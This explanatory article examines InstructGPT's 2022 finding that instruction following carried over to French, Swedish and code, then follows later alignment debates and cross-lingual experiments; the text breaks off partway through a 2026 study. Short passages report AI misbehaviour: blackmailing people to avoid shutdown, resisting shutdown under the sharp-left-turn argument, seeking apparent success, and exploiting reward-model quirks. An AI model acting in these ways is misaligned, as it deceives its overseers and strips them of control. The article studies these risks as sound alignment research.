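# InstructGPT's generalization to other languages and to code: the 2022 finding and what it shows about alignment

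## What did OpenAI observe in InstructGPT, and how good was the evidence?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback so that it would do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and compares InstructGPT with GPT-3, mostly on everyday requests in English. It also reports that the largest InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although both kinds of request were very rare in its fine-tuning data. The researchers thought this hinted that alignment training (training a model to act as people intend) might carry over to inputs that nobody had supervised. The published evidence consists of four prompts, each with one answer from each of two models, plus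 the researchers' impressions from using the models.

### From continuing text to following instructions

GPT-3 is a base model, meaning that OpenAI trained it only to predict text. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or fragments of words). The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, most from a filtered crawl of the web.

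Nothing in this procedure marks a request as something to fulfil. On the web, a line asking for a story may be followed by a story or by the next item in a teacher's list of writing exercises, and a base model continues with whatever looks likely. In one of OpenAI's published samples, the prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 produced three more definitions, each followed by the same request. Users worked around this by writing prompts that the answer would naturally continue, often by putting several worked examples before the real question. Brown and colleagues called prompting with several examples the few-shot setting. A prompt with an instruction and no examples is zero-shot.

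Instruction following means doing what a prompt asks, as opposed to merely continuing its text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to do it in three steps.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which GPT-3 learned to imitate answers to prompts written by about 40 contractors. Contractors also wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in this training set, and the rest came from customers trying earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website.

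Next came a reward model, a second model that scores how good an answer is. For each of 33,207 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The reward model, with 6 billion parameters, takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$. For every pair in which a contractor preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, training reduces the loss

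$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs from one prompt. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability, so the gap stands for the log odds that a person would prefer the one answer to the other.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The model answered prompts from a set of 31,144, all from customers, and the reward model scored each answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Using human rankings this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). No person reviewed the individual answers at this stage, so the answer to a French prompt was scored only by a reward model trained on very few rankings of French answers.

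The variant that OpenAI called InstructGPT is PPO-ptx, which mixes ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues had training maximize this objective:

$$\text{objective}(\phi)=E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log\pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\phi^{RL}$ is the model being trained and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the supervised model it started from. The first term rewards answers that the reward model scores highly. The $\beta$ term ($\beta = 0.02$) penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model's probabilities. The $\gamma$ term ($\gamma = 27.8$) rewards it for predicting general text well. The researchers added this term because plain PPO had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

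OpenAI drew the text for this term from GPT-3's training data, largely web pages. It used eight passages for every answer in the reinforcement learning, or about two million passages for the 256,000 answers in a run. It had also mixed 10% of such text into the supervised training of the starting model, so InstructGPT kept training on general text through both stages.

### How rare were other languages and code?

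Ouyang and colleagues ran an automatic language classifier over the prompts for all three steps, about 110,000 including the validation set. It classified about 96% as English, but they suspected that it made errors and that the true share might be 99% or more. That means about 4,400 prompts were not in English by the classifier's count, or 1,100 or fewer if their guess was right.

The training portions alone contain 77,076 prompts, which lowers the range to roughly 770 to 3,080 non-English prompts if every portion had the same mix of languages. Only the prompts for SFT and the reward model came with human answers or rankings, and on the same assumption 460 to 1,840 of those were not in English. About 130 to 510 non-English prompts had written answers. That number may well have been lower, because the contractors, who were mostly English speakers, wrote most of the prompts in the SFT set.

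Not every evaluation had a competent judge. The researchers told contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise, but some used a translation service to assess simple instructions in languages they did not speak.

Although other languages were scarce in the data, the paper's list has 36 entries besides English, including Spanish, French, Swedish, Malayalam and Tibetan. Some of the rarer entries could be classifier errors. The count also covers only the language of the instruction, so it misses English prompts that ask for an answer in another language. One of the paper's example prompts, which the researchers made up to resemble real customer prompts, asks for a translation into Spanish.

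OpenAI did not report what share of the fine-tuning data was code, saying only that code and non-English text formed a "tiny minority" of it. Another of the illustrative prompts consists of some Java code and a question about which programming language it is in, so the data included some code too.

Out-of-distribution generalization means behaving as intended on kinds of input that were absent or rare in training. Ouyang and colleagues described French and code instructions as outside the fine-tuning distribution, but the data they reported show that these were rare rather than absent. A few hundred examples might be enough to teach a large model to answer in French, and the 2022 results don't rule that out. Later researchers had to vary the amount of non-English data to find out.

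GPT-3 had already been trained on a lot of French before any fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues report that its training text was 93% English and 7% other languages by word count. *On the Multilingual Capabilities of Very Large-Scale English Language Models* (2021), an outside study of the model, points out that they deliberately filtered web pages for quality but not for language. *Beyond English* (2025), a study of translated prompts, puts French at 1.82% of the tokens, German at 1.47%, Spanish at 0.77% and Swedish at 0.11%. The total was so large that these small shares still included about 3.6 billion tokens of French and 221 million of Swedish. OpenAI's table of the data lists web pages, books and Wikipedia, with no separate entry for code.

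That was enough for GPT-3 to work in French. Brown and colleagues measured its translations with BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation's wording matches a human translation. With only an instruction in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 21.2 from French into English and 25.2 from English into French. With several dozen example translations in the prompt and no change to the model's parameters, the scores rose to 39.2 and 32.6.

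So the habit of treating a prompt as a request had to carry over to French, but fine-tuning did not have to teach InstructGPT the language. This is called cross-lingual transfer, where a behaviour trained in one language appears in another.

The text-prediction term also kept exposing the model to other languages. If its two million passages had the same mix as GPT-3's training data, the non-English text amounted to about 140,000 passages, compared with a few thousand non-English instructions at most. Plain web text doesn't teach a model to follow instructions, but it may have helped the model retain its French.

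### The four samples

OpenAI cherry-picked prompts that would show the behaviour, but printed a random answer from each of the two 175-billion-parameter models instead of the best of several. This avoids bias from selecting the answers, but the examples still don't show how often the behaviour occurs on requests that nobody selected.

The models also ran at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. InstructGPT ran at 1 and GPT-3 at 0.7, because GPT-3 performs poorly at high temperatures. The researchers thought this slightly disadvantaged InstructGPT, so the difference is not a reason to discount the comparison.

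The French prompt asks for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 answered with three more writing exercises in French, one of them about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel in time. InstructGPT wrote the story in French. The story is slightly muddled (the tense shifts from past to present, and the frog crosses the Roman forum before she gets to Greece), but it is clearly an attempt to follow the prompt. However, the prompt ends with the words "en français", so the user explicitly asked for an answer in French as well as writing in French.

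The Swedish prompt is for the same story and does not specify a language. GPT-3 again produced more exercises, in Swedish, such as an invitation to write about something the reader regrets. InstructGPT wrote the story in English, except for the Swedish word for frog, "groda", which it used twice. It clearly followed the prompt's content, since the story includes the frog, the time travel and ancient Greece. But a person who writes a prompt in Swedish presumably wants to read the story in Swedish, and GPT-3 did better on language, although it did not write the story.

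The Swedish sample was not an isolated case. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Answering in a language other than the one the user wrote in or asked for is now called language confusion. InstructGPT may have succeeded in French because the prompt included the words "en français", or because GPT-3's training data held about 16 times as much French as Swedish. One sample in each language cannot separate the two explanations. A French prompt without those words, or a Swedish one that explicitly asked for Swedish, would have been an easy check, but the published samples include neither.

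One code prompt shows a short Python function that computes a binomial coefficient (the number of ways to choose $r$ things from $n$) and asks what the list `C` is for. GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options, all of the form "to store the value of" some entry of `C`, and chose none of them. InstructGPT explained in prose that the list stores the binomial coefficients as the function goes through different values of $n$ and $r$. The paper calls this answer not quite correct. $n$ and $r$ actually stay fixed while the function runs. The list holds a row of Pascal's triangle, which the function updates in place $n$ times before it returns the entry at position $r$.

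The authors noted that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time, so the printed example, in which only InstructGPT answers, shows a starker contrast than is typical. This is the only frequency they gave in the comparison. They did not report how often InstructGPT answers the question, or how often either model's answer is correct.

The other code prompt shows a prime sieve, a program that finds prime numbers by crossing out multiples, and asks what the code does and how it works. This sample hardly supports the contrast. GPT-3 did what the prompt asked. It identified the program as the classic prime sieve and said that it works by eliminating the multiples of each prime, then got some details wrong. InstructGPT gave a tidier description, but it left out the crossing-out of multiples, which is the central step of a sieve, and wrongly said that the list of primes starts out containing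 2. GPT-3, a base model, could probably cope because the prompt ends with the word "Description:", and a description is the natural continuation. The researchers described InstructGPT's performance here as far from perfect.

Together, the samples are decent evidence that InstructGPT would treat a French or Swedish prompt as a request where GPT-3 would not. The evidence for code is weaker, even though OpenAI's researchers were more confident about it. They wrote that the model answers questions about code "reliably", but claimed only that it can follow instructions in other languages.

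### Comparisons that are missing

Ouyang and colleagues said they had not tracked these behaviours quantitatively. "Reliably", "often" and "rarely" are their impressions from using the models and were not measured on a set of test prompts.

GPT-3 also received the bare prompts, although the researchers had a stronger baseline in their main evaluation, GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix that puts it into an instruction-following mode. Two of them had each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and they kept the one with the highest reward-model score. On ordinary prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with the prefix 71% of the time. The prefix might have narrowed the gap in French and on code too. The researchers wrote more generally that GPT-3 can perform these tasks but needs more careful prompting. The samples are therefore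 evidence of what the models do by default, but provide little evidence of what GPT-3 could do with better prompting.

It is also unclear which part of the training produced the effect. The published samples compare GPT-3 only with the finished PPO-ptx model. The researchers also had a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one trained with plain PPO and no text-prediction term, and versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions. They printed no answers from any of these models to the French, Swedish or code prompts. If the SFT model would also have written the frog story, imitating some thirteen thousand answers was enough, and the rankings and reinforcement learning added nothing to this particular effect.

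Above all, the researchers trained no version of InstructGPT without the non-English prompts. Such a version would have shown whether the model was generalizing from English or drawing on the few examples it had in other languages. They also didn't run the equivalent test for code.

The observation took up a few paragraphs in a long paper about something else, and Ouyang and colleagues hedged it appropriately, writing that alignment methods "could" generalize in this way "in some cases".

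### The translation scores

One benchmark in the 2022 work did involve another language, and it came with numbers. The researchers tested translation from French into English on 1,500 sentence pairs. These are the BLEU scores of the 175-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 38.92 | 39.93 |
| SFT | 36.90 | 35.07 |
| PPO | 24.16 | 26.58 |
| PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) | 34.28 | 36.76 |

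GPT-3, which is said not to follow instructions, scored highest on the French-to-English translation test, and it did so at the two smaller model sizes as well. The prompt format explains this. Each prompt opened with an instruction in English, gave a sentence after the label "French:" and stopped at the label "English:". The researchers cut off the output at the first line break. A base model can produce the translation just by continuing this obvious pattern, which would be there even if the instruction were in another language or missing.

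The scores therefore measure how well a model translates French into English, not whether it follows instructions given in French. A model that answered every prompt in English, as InstructGPT answered the Swedish one, would lose no points for doing so, because the correct answer is always in English.

The table is more useful on the text-prediction term. Plain PPO lowered the model's zero-shot score by almost 15 points, and PPO-ptx recovered about two thirds of that. The researchers gave no error bars for translation, and BLEU cannot distinguish a model that has lost some of its French from one that now translates more freely. But the drop is large, and it suggests that reinforcement learning on almost entirely English prompts can damage a model's handling of French unless something counteracts it. The frog story came from the model with the text-prediction term, and the researchers could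 have checked with a single prompt whether plain PPO would also have written it in French.

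## How did OpenAI's alignment researchers use the result?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the French and code results were exciting because they suggested the models had generalized the idea of following instructions. The models kept some of their alignment even on tasks where they got very little direct supervision. The researchers thought it would be too expensive to have people supervise every task a model performs. If the training carries over, a developer needs to supervise only some of the tasks.

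The paper's abstract doesn't mention the finding, but its discussion section lists it as one of three lessons for alignment research. The wording there is as cautious as in the results section, referring only to "some evidence". The other two lessons are that the fine-tuning took little computation (less than 2% of what went into GPT-3) and that the researchers were able to limit damage to the model's other abilities.

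The same results also show a failure to generalize. InstructGPT sometimes accepted false premises in instructions, and the researchers suspected this was because the training set had few prompts of this kind. French prompts were rare too, yet InstructGPT handled at least some of them well, so rarity alone doesn't predict where the training will carry over.

### From a side result to a research question

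The finding played little visible part in OpenAI's plans at first. *Our approach to alignment research*, which OpenAI published in August 2022, says a good deal about InstructGPT but does not mention the finding. Jan Leike (who co-led the alignment team), John Schulman and Jeff Wu wrote it, and all three had worked on InstructGPT. They called RLHF fundamentally limited because it requires people to be able to evaluate the model's work accurately. Their main remedy was to train models to help people evaluate that work. They also conceded that the plan underemphasized robustness, the study of how models behave on unfamiliar inputs.

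Leike later wrote on Twitter that the team still did not know why a model trained almost exclusively on English followed instructions in other languages, and that he wished someone would figure it out.

Leike discussed the result again in July 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. OpenAI had just announced its Superalignment team, which Leike led with the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. Leike used InstructGPT to illustrate the wider scientific puzzle of how neural networks behave on inputs unlike their training data. He would ask the model in German for a summary, and it would write the summary in English. It had clearly understood the German and done the task, but he did not know what mechanism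 inside the model was responsible, or why refusals often failed to carry over in the same way.

Leike described the result a little more favorably than the InstructGPT paper did. He recalled that the model was "really good" at following instructions in other languages, but the paper says it "sometimes" did so.

### Why Leike had planned to avoid the problem

Leike told Filan that he originally planned not to rely on out-of-distribution generalization at all, because it didn't work well in neural networks and researchers didn't understand it well. He wanted the tasks that people checked to come from the same distribution as those they didn't. Machine-learning researchers call this the IID ("independent and identically distributed") setting.

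The advantage of the IID setting is that reviewers can use a random sample to estimate how often the model fails on the prompts they didn't check. Suppose they check 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find nothing wrong. If the model failed on 0.1% of prompts, they would see no failures in a sample of that size only about 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$), so they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower. But if all 3,000 prompts were in English, this calculation doesn't apply to prompts in French.

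According to Leike's essay *What is inner alignment?*, a developer could respond to a distribution shift by retraining the model on the new inputs, but would need to detect the shift and have a reliable way to evaluate the model on those inputs. In high-stakes settings, the model would also have to avoid dangerous actions until it was retrained. In one of the essay's examples, researchers trained a program to reach a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red gem and a yellow star. It went for the star. The program could still find its way through mazes, but its training had not determined whether the goal was a colour or a shape.

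Leike also imagines a model that learns to play board games from written rules. If people described a new game in an unfamiliar way, "for example using a different language", the model might misunderstand the aim and plan well for the wrong one. This doesn't contradict the InstructGPT paper's optimism about generalization to other languages, since a model may cope with one change of language and not another. But the contrast shows why Leike wanted a theory of when generalization works.

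By the interview, he had become more open to relying on it. OpenAI had recently started a generalization team, where Collin Burns led much of the work, and Sutskever had also been pressing the question. The team asked whether a model trained on easy tasks, which people can supervise, would behave as intended on harder ones. According to the Superalignment announcement, which *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* quotes and criticizes, OpenAI wanted to understand and control this kind of generalization.

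To study generalization from easy to hard problems, the researchers split existing datasets into the two groups, counting a problem as easy if a small model got it right. They looked for ways to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole dataset. Because the hard problems had known answers, the researchers could measure how well training on easy problems carried over to them. Leike hoped that a reward model trained on easy tasks could eventually supply the training signal for hard ones, or serve as an independent check on a model trained some other way.

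### Weak-to-strong generalization

This work led to OpenAI's paper on weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. The researchers fine-tuned a large model on labels from a much smaller and less accurate one, which stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They compared the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

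$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{large model with weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels}-\text{small model}}$$

A score of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The large models usually beat their supervisors, but with plain fine-tuning they did much worse than they would have with correct labels.

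In his companion essay, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike mentions InstructGPT only in a footnote about how much better the contractors were at judging answers than at writing them. He does not mention the other languages. In another footnote, he calls generalization from training to deployment "quite different" from weak-to-strong generalization, although he says similar techniques might help with both. The French result is an example of training-to-deployment generalization, because InstructGPT's supervisors were competent but worked almost entirely in English. In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor's labels were often wrong.

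In the essay, Leike was also wary of relying on generalization. He wrote that using the method on tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith", and that he was "not a fan" of taking it. He expected superhuman models to recognize when people were taking that leap, which would make it a natural moment for a model to turn on them. He preferred to use the method to check other techniques or to reduce how much human feedback they need. His view had only partly changed since the original plan.

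Nor did the language finding become one of his main grounds for optimism. In the interview he put the chance that some version of OpenAI's plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier, and gave five reasons:

- The evidence of recent years had been encouraging.
- Researchers could measure progress and improve on it.
- The immediate goal was only a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability.
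- Evaluating work is easier than producing it.
- Language models suit much of alignment research.

InstructGPT came up under the first of the five sources of optimism, but for a different result. People preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model a hundred times its size. Leike had listed the same five sources in a December 2022 essay, whose opening appears in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*.

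In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever. The essay does not mention the InstructGPT finding either. He bases his optimism on tests in which one AI tries to draw another into misbehaving, and on the success of simple, targeted training. For instance, Anthropic made training data specifically to address agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the measured rate of this behaviour was essentially zero. Finding a failure and training against it is closer to Leike's original plan than to trusting that good behaviour will spread by itself.

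Leike cautioned that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand the models' output. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

### Does following French instructions show that alignment generalizes?

GPT-3 already knew French, which supports OpenAI's reading. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would use its abilities as people asked, and InstructGPT did so in French with little French supervision. Leike told Filan that he expected advanced systems, too, to know what people want, and that the hard part would be getting them to act on it. He compared the danger to a competent sociopath who knows exactly what others want and decides not to do it.

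However, GPT-3 learned French before the alignment training, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model gains a major new ability afterwards. A closer test of that would be to align a model that knows no French, teach it French from ordinary text, and then see whether it follows French instructions.

Ouyang and colleagues defined alignment as being helpful, truthful and harmless, so following instructions is only part of it. They wrote that perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation was that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. If instruction following generalizes to another language but truthfulness and harmlessness do not, the model becomes easier to misuse in that language.

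The other difficulty is that people could have judged the model's work in French. Anyone who reads French can check the frog story, and OpenAI could have hired French-speaking contractors. The obstacle was expense, and generalization that avoids it is useful. But OpenAI's longer-term worry was about work that nobody can evaluate reliably, however much they are paid. Its example was finding every flaw in a large body of code.

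RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, so a model might learn to do what the user wants, or it might learn to produce whatever a rater would like. On a request for a short story, both would lead to nearly the same answer, whether in English or in French, so success in French isn't evidence of which one the model learned. They would lead to different answers when a wrong answer looks good and the rater can't detect the error. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests, speculatively, that recent models have a fairly general tendency to seek apparent success, sometimes at the expense of other objectives. If so, the wrong behaviour has also generalized across many kinds of task.

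### Do capabilities generalize further than alignment?

Some researchers expect alignment to fail just when a model's abilities start to reach far beyond its training. The best-known version of this argument is *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Soares argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well. These lessons share a logical structure, so a system that has learned enough of them can apply them almost anywhere. But that structure doesn't determine the system's goals, and nothing comparable leads it to adopt its developers' goals. A capable system also has reason to avoid being shut down, whatever its goals, and this would weaken any habit of accepting shutdown that it learned in training. Soares therefore predicts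 a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities increase sharply but its alignment does not keep up.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, and one result was a desire for sex. But when people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than making it their own goal to pass on their genes.

InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French would probably not change Soares's mind. He expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and he expects this to create a false sense of security. That makes his thesis hard to test in advance, which he admits is inconvenient. But he names some things that could change his mind, including a technical understanding of intelligence and seeing systems pass certain levels of ability without the turn.

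*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a 2026 essay written at the AI company Goodfire, gives a version of the argument that depends less on evolution. Suppose a model learns a bad rule of thumb about logarithms. Eventually a calculation will come out wrong or a program will fail, and a capable model can trace the error and correct it. A slight desire to make people dependent on the model would cause no such errors, so the model would have no reason to remove the desire unless it already wanted what its developers want.

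InstructGPT's English answer to the Swedish prompt is a harmless illustration, since nothing in the story itself would reveal the mistake.

Critics reject the comparison with evolution. Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, summarizes Quintin Pope's 2023 case. He argues that people pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more of what they learned. Because language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, Pope sees no reason to expect them to repeat that jump. If abilities grow more gradually, developers have a chance to notice and correct alignment failures along the way. The record up to InstructGPT fits this view, since GPT-3's ability to work in French did not stop the alignment training from working in that language.

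Beren Millidge made a stronger claim in 2024, arguing that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. One reason to think so is that language models learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, as OpenAI noted in 2022. According to Leike, though, knowing what people value is the easier half of the problem.

Byrnes thinks Pope's argument leaves out that people also judge which ideas make sense, discard the bad ones and build on the rest, which has taken them far beyond anything their ancestors could have taught them. An AI that did the same could meet situations its alignment training had never prepared it for. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will learn on their own and how closely people will supervise them. InstructGPT answered one prompt at a time and learned nothing from its own answers, so its success in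 French is evidence about the closely supervised kind of system.

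## Have controlled experiments confirmed the effect, and what explains it?

Later experiments confirmed that instruction following carries over between languages, even when all the fine-tuning data is in one language. They also help explain why InstructGPT answered a Swedish prompt in English. Doing the task and answering in the user's language are partly separate behaviors, and English-only training teaches the first more reliably than the second. Researchers have done much less to test whether instruction following carries over to code.

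### Training in a single language

OpenAI never fine-tuned a model on English alone and then tested it in other languages. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), Shaham, Herzig and colleagues ran this experiment with PaLM 2, a Google model trained on text in hundreds of languages. They took 4,640 English instructions with answers, machine-translated them into 11 other languages, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the 12 languages.

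The researchers tested every copy on 617 new instructions in all 12 languages. To score a copy in Czech, for example, they compared its answers with those of the copy tuned entirely on Czech, giving 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. A score of 50% means the copy does as well in Czech as one trained on thousands of Czech examples. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's 75% to 80% of the time in the four languages the researchers checked.

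Every copy could follow instructions in languages it had not been tuned on. The copy tuned on English had the highest average score and the one tuned on Hindi had the lowest, but even the Hindi copy scored above 30% in 9 of the 11 other languages.

The researchers then replaced 40 of the English examples with examples in the 11 other languages, fewer than four per language, and scores in those languages rose markedly. In another run, they included only five of the languages. A similarly tiny share of non-English examples also raised scores in the six languages they left out, including Czech, Hebrew and Chinese. Dividing the same number of examples among three or four languages brought the average score in unseen languages to almost 50%, and adding more languages helped little.

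A few dozen non-English examples can make a visible difference, even in languages they don't include, and InstructGPT's supervised data probably held more than that, an estimated 130 to 510. So we can't count the French frog story as a clean case of generalization from English. But the single-language runs show that some transfer happens without any such examples, which supports OpenAI's guess about the general effect.

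Shaham and colleagues read through the answers and found that, unlike InstructGPT, their models consistently replied in the language of the instruction, whichever language they had been tuned on. They suspected this was because PaLM 2's original training included so many languages. GPT-3's training text, by contrast, was 93% English.

### How many languages does an English-centric model need?

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, studied models closer to GPT-3 in this respect, mainly Llama 2, a Meta model whose training data was about 90% English. They kept the fine-tuning set at 3,200 examples and replaced 200 English examples with Spanish ones, then another 200 with Russian ones, and so on up to five additional languages. They gave the models 300 translated prompts and had GPT-3.5 rate the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

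Adding one language to the English data raised scores significantly in most other languages, and the gains levelled off at about three languages in total. Whether the test language was in the fine-tuning data made no substantial difference. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did much better than the 7-billion one, but it also needed a second fine-tuning language.

Kew and colleagues concluded that two or three languages are both necessary and sufficient for effective transfer. The claim that they are necessary depends on how the researchers scored the answers. GPT-3.5, which graded them, sometimes missed that an answer was in the wrong language, so the researchers automatically gave such answers the lowest score, 1. InstructGPT's English story about the frog would have received the same score as no story. Part of the improvement must therefore come from models switching to the right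 language, and the scores don't show how well the English-only model otherwise followed the instructions.

Their other tests support the same conclusion. Adding languages brought no consistent gain on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether one sentence follows from another, tasks that don't require the model to write in the user's language. When they tuned Llama 2 on a larger set of conversations in more than 30 languages, it answered in the user's language almost every time, unlike the English-only version.

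The base model's knowledge still limited the results. Answers in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic stayed poor however many languages the researchers added. Software could correctly identify the language of many of these answers, but they were mostly nonsense. Languages that Kew and colleagues class as medium-resource for Llama 2 did benefit from the added languages. GPT-3 had seen about 221 million tokens of Swedish, near the bottom of that range, so it may well have known enough Swedish for slightly different fine-tuning data to produce a Swedish story.

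### Measuring language confusion

Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a benchmark for this failure, with prompts in 15 languages. A response passes if software identifies every line as in the language the user wanted. In the simpler setting, users write in their own language and implicitly expect an answer in it. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o passed about 99% of the time, so OpenAI had largely fixed the problem by then. Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct passed only 46% of the time overall, with 89% in French, 31% in German and 0% in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1, reached 99%.

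Llama 2 70B Instruct did much better in French (88%) than in German (59%), although the two languages had almost equal shares of its training data. This suggests that the amount of training text in a language is not the only thing that matters, and that InstructGPT might have answered the frog story prompt in French even without the words "en français". It is only weak evidence, because the French and German prompts came partly from different collections.

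Fine-tuning appears to cause much of the confusion. In six languages that either don't use the Latin alphabet or, like Vietnamese, differ greatly from English, the Llama 2 base model passed 98.5% of the time and the instruction-tuned version passed 6% of the time. A base model can pass just by continuing in the language of the prompt, as GPT-3 did when it answered the Swedish prompt with more Swedish exercises, so its score doesn't show that it did the task. But the drop shows that the tuned model had a strong bias toward English that it acquired in tuning.

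To find the cause, Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned a base model from their own company, Cohere, in several ways. In the table, preference tuning means further training towards answers that people or another judge prefer. The last column covers English prompts that ask for an answer in another language.

| Version of Command R Base | User writes in own language | English prompt requests another language |
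|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 86.2% | 1.1% |
| No tuning, five worked examples in the prompt | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| English-only SFT | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| English-only SFT and preference tuning | 74.3% | 85.7% |
| SFT with 10% non-English data | 98.3% | 78.2% |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9% | 89.4% |

English-only tuning reduced how often the model answered in the right language from 86% to 78%, and making 10% of the supervised data non-English almost eliminated the problem. InstructGPT's non-English share was about 1% to 4%, which may have been too little for a base model trained mostly on English. Llama 2's drop was far larger, so the language of the tuning data probably doesn't fully explain it.

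The last column also shows that English-only tuning can teach a model to obey an explicit request for another language. One would expect this if the model treats "reply in French" as one more instruction. When a Swedish prompt doesn't say which language to use, the model has to learn some other way that the user expects an answer in Swedish.

Random sampling probably doesn't explain the Swedish sample, although OpenAI ran InstructGPT at temperature 1. Cohere's finished Command R inserted more stray English words when the temperature was raised to 1, but between 96.8% and 98.9% of its responses had every line in the right language at every sampling setting tried.

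Newer models still mix languages, though in smaller ways. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, had models translate into Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai and counted responses with at least one character from the wrong script. Latin letters wrongly appeared in 0.67% of responses from GPT-5-Chat, 0.35% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.07% from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. These rates aren't comparable with the pass rates above, since a single stray letter is a much milder error than a whole answer in English. Zhang and colleagues also note that training models to reason seems to bring the problem back. DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages during its training, and rewarding it for keeping to one language made it perform slightly worse.

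### Can a reward model judge answers in another language?

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning relied on a reward model trained on very few rankings of French answers. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models trained in one language could improve a language model in another. Judges compared the resulting model with the same model after only supervised fine-tuning, on summarization in six languages and open-ended dialogue in three.

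The improved model was usually better. In the most successful cases, people preferred its answers more than 70% of the time. In the summarization task, when the reward model simply picked the best of several summaries, an AI judge preferred the improved version 58.8% of the time on average across all 30 pairs of different languages (50% would mean no improvement). English was generally a good language for training the reward model.

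Sometimes a reward model from another language even worked better than one from the same language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns quirks, such as giving higher scores to certain words, which a language model can exploit more easily when both work in the same language. Their evidence is slight, since word counts alone predicted the reward models' scores only a little better in their own language than in others (65% of the variation versus 63%).

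So InstructGPT's reward model could probably tell a good French story from a bad one. But Wu and colleagues mostly started from models that had already learned the task from examples in the target language. Their success doesn't show that an English reward model would correct a model that answers Swedish prompts in English. A reward model trained on few comparisons between Swedish and English answers has had little chance to learn that the language matters.

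### A replication on recent models

The largest recent test, *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026), reports 220 fine-tuning runs on base models of up to 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen-3 and Google's Gemma-3 families. The models learned either to solve school mathematics problems or to call software tools in response to a user's request. The training data for each added language were translations of the same examples.

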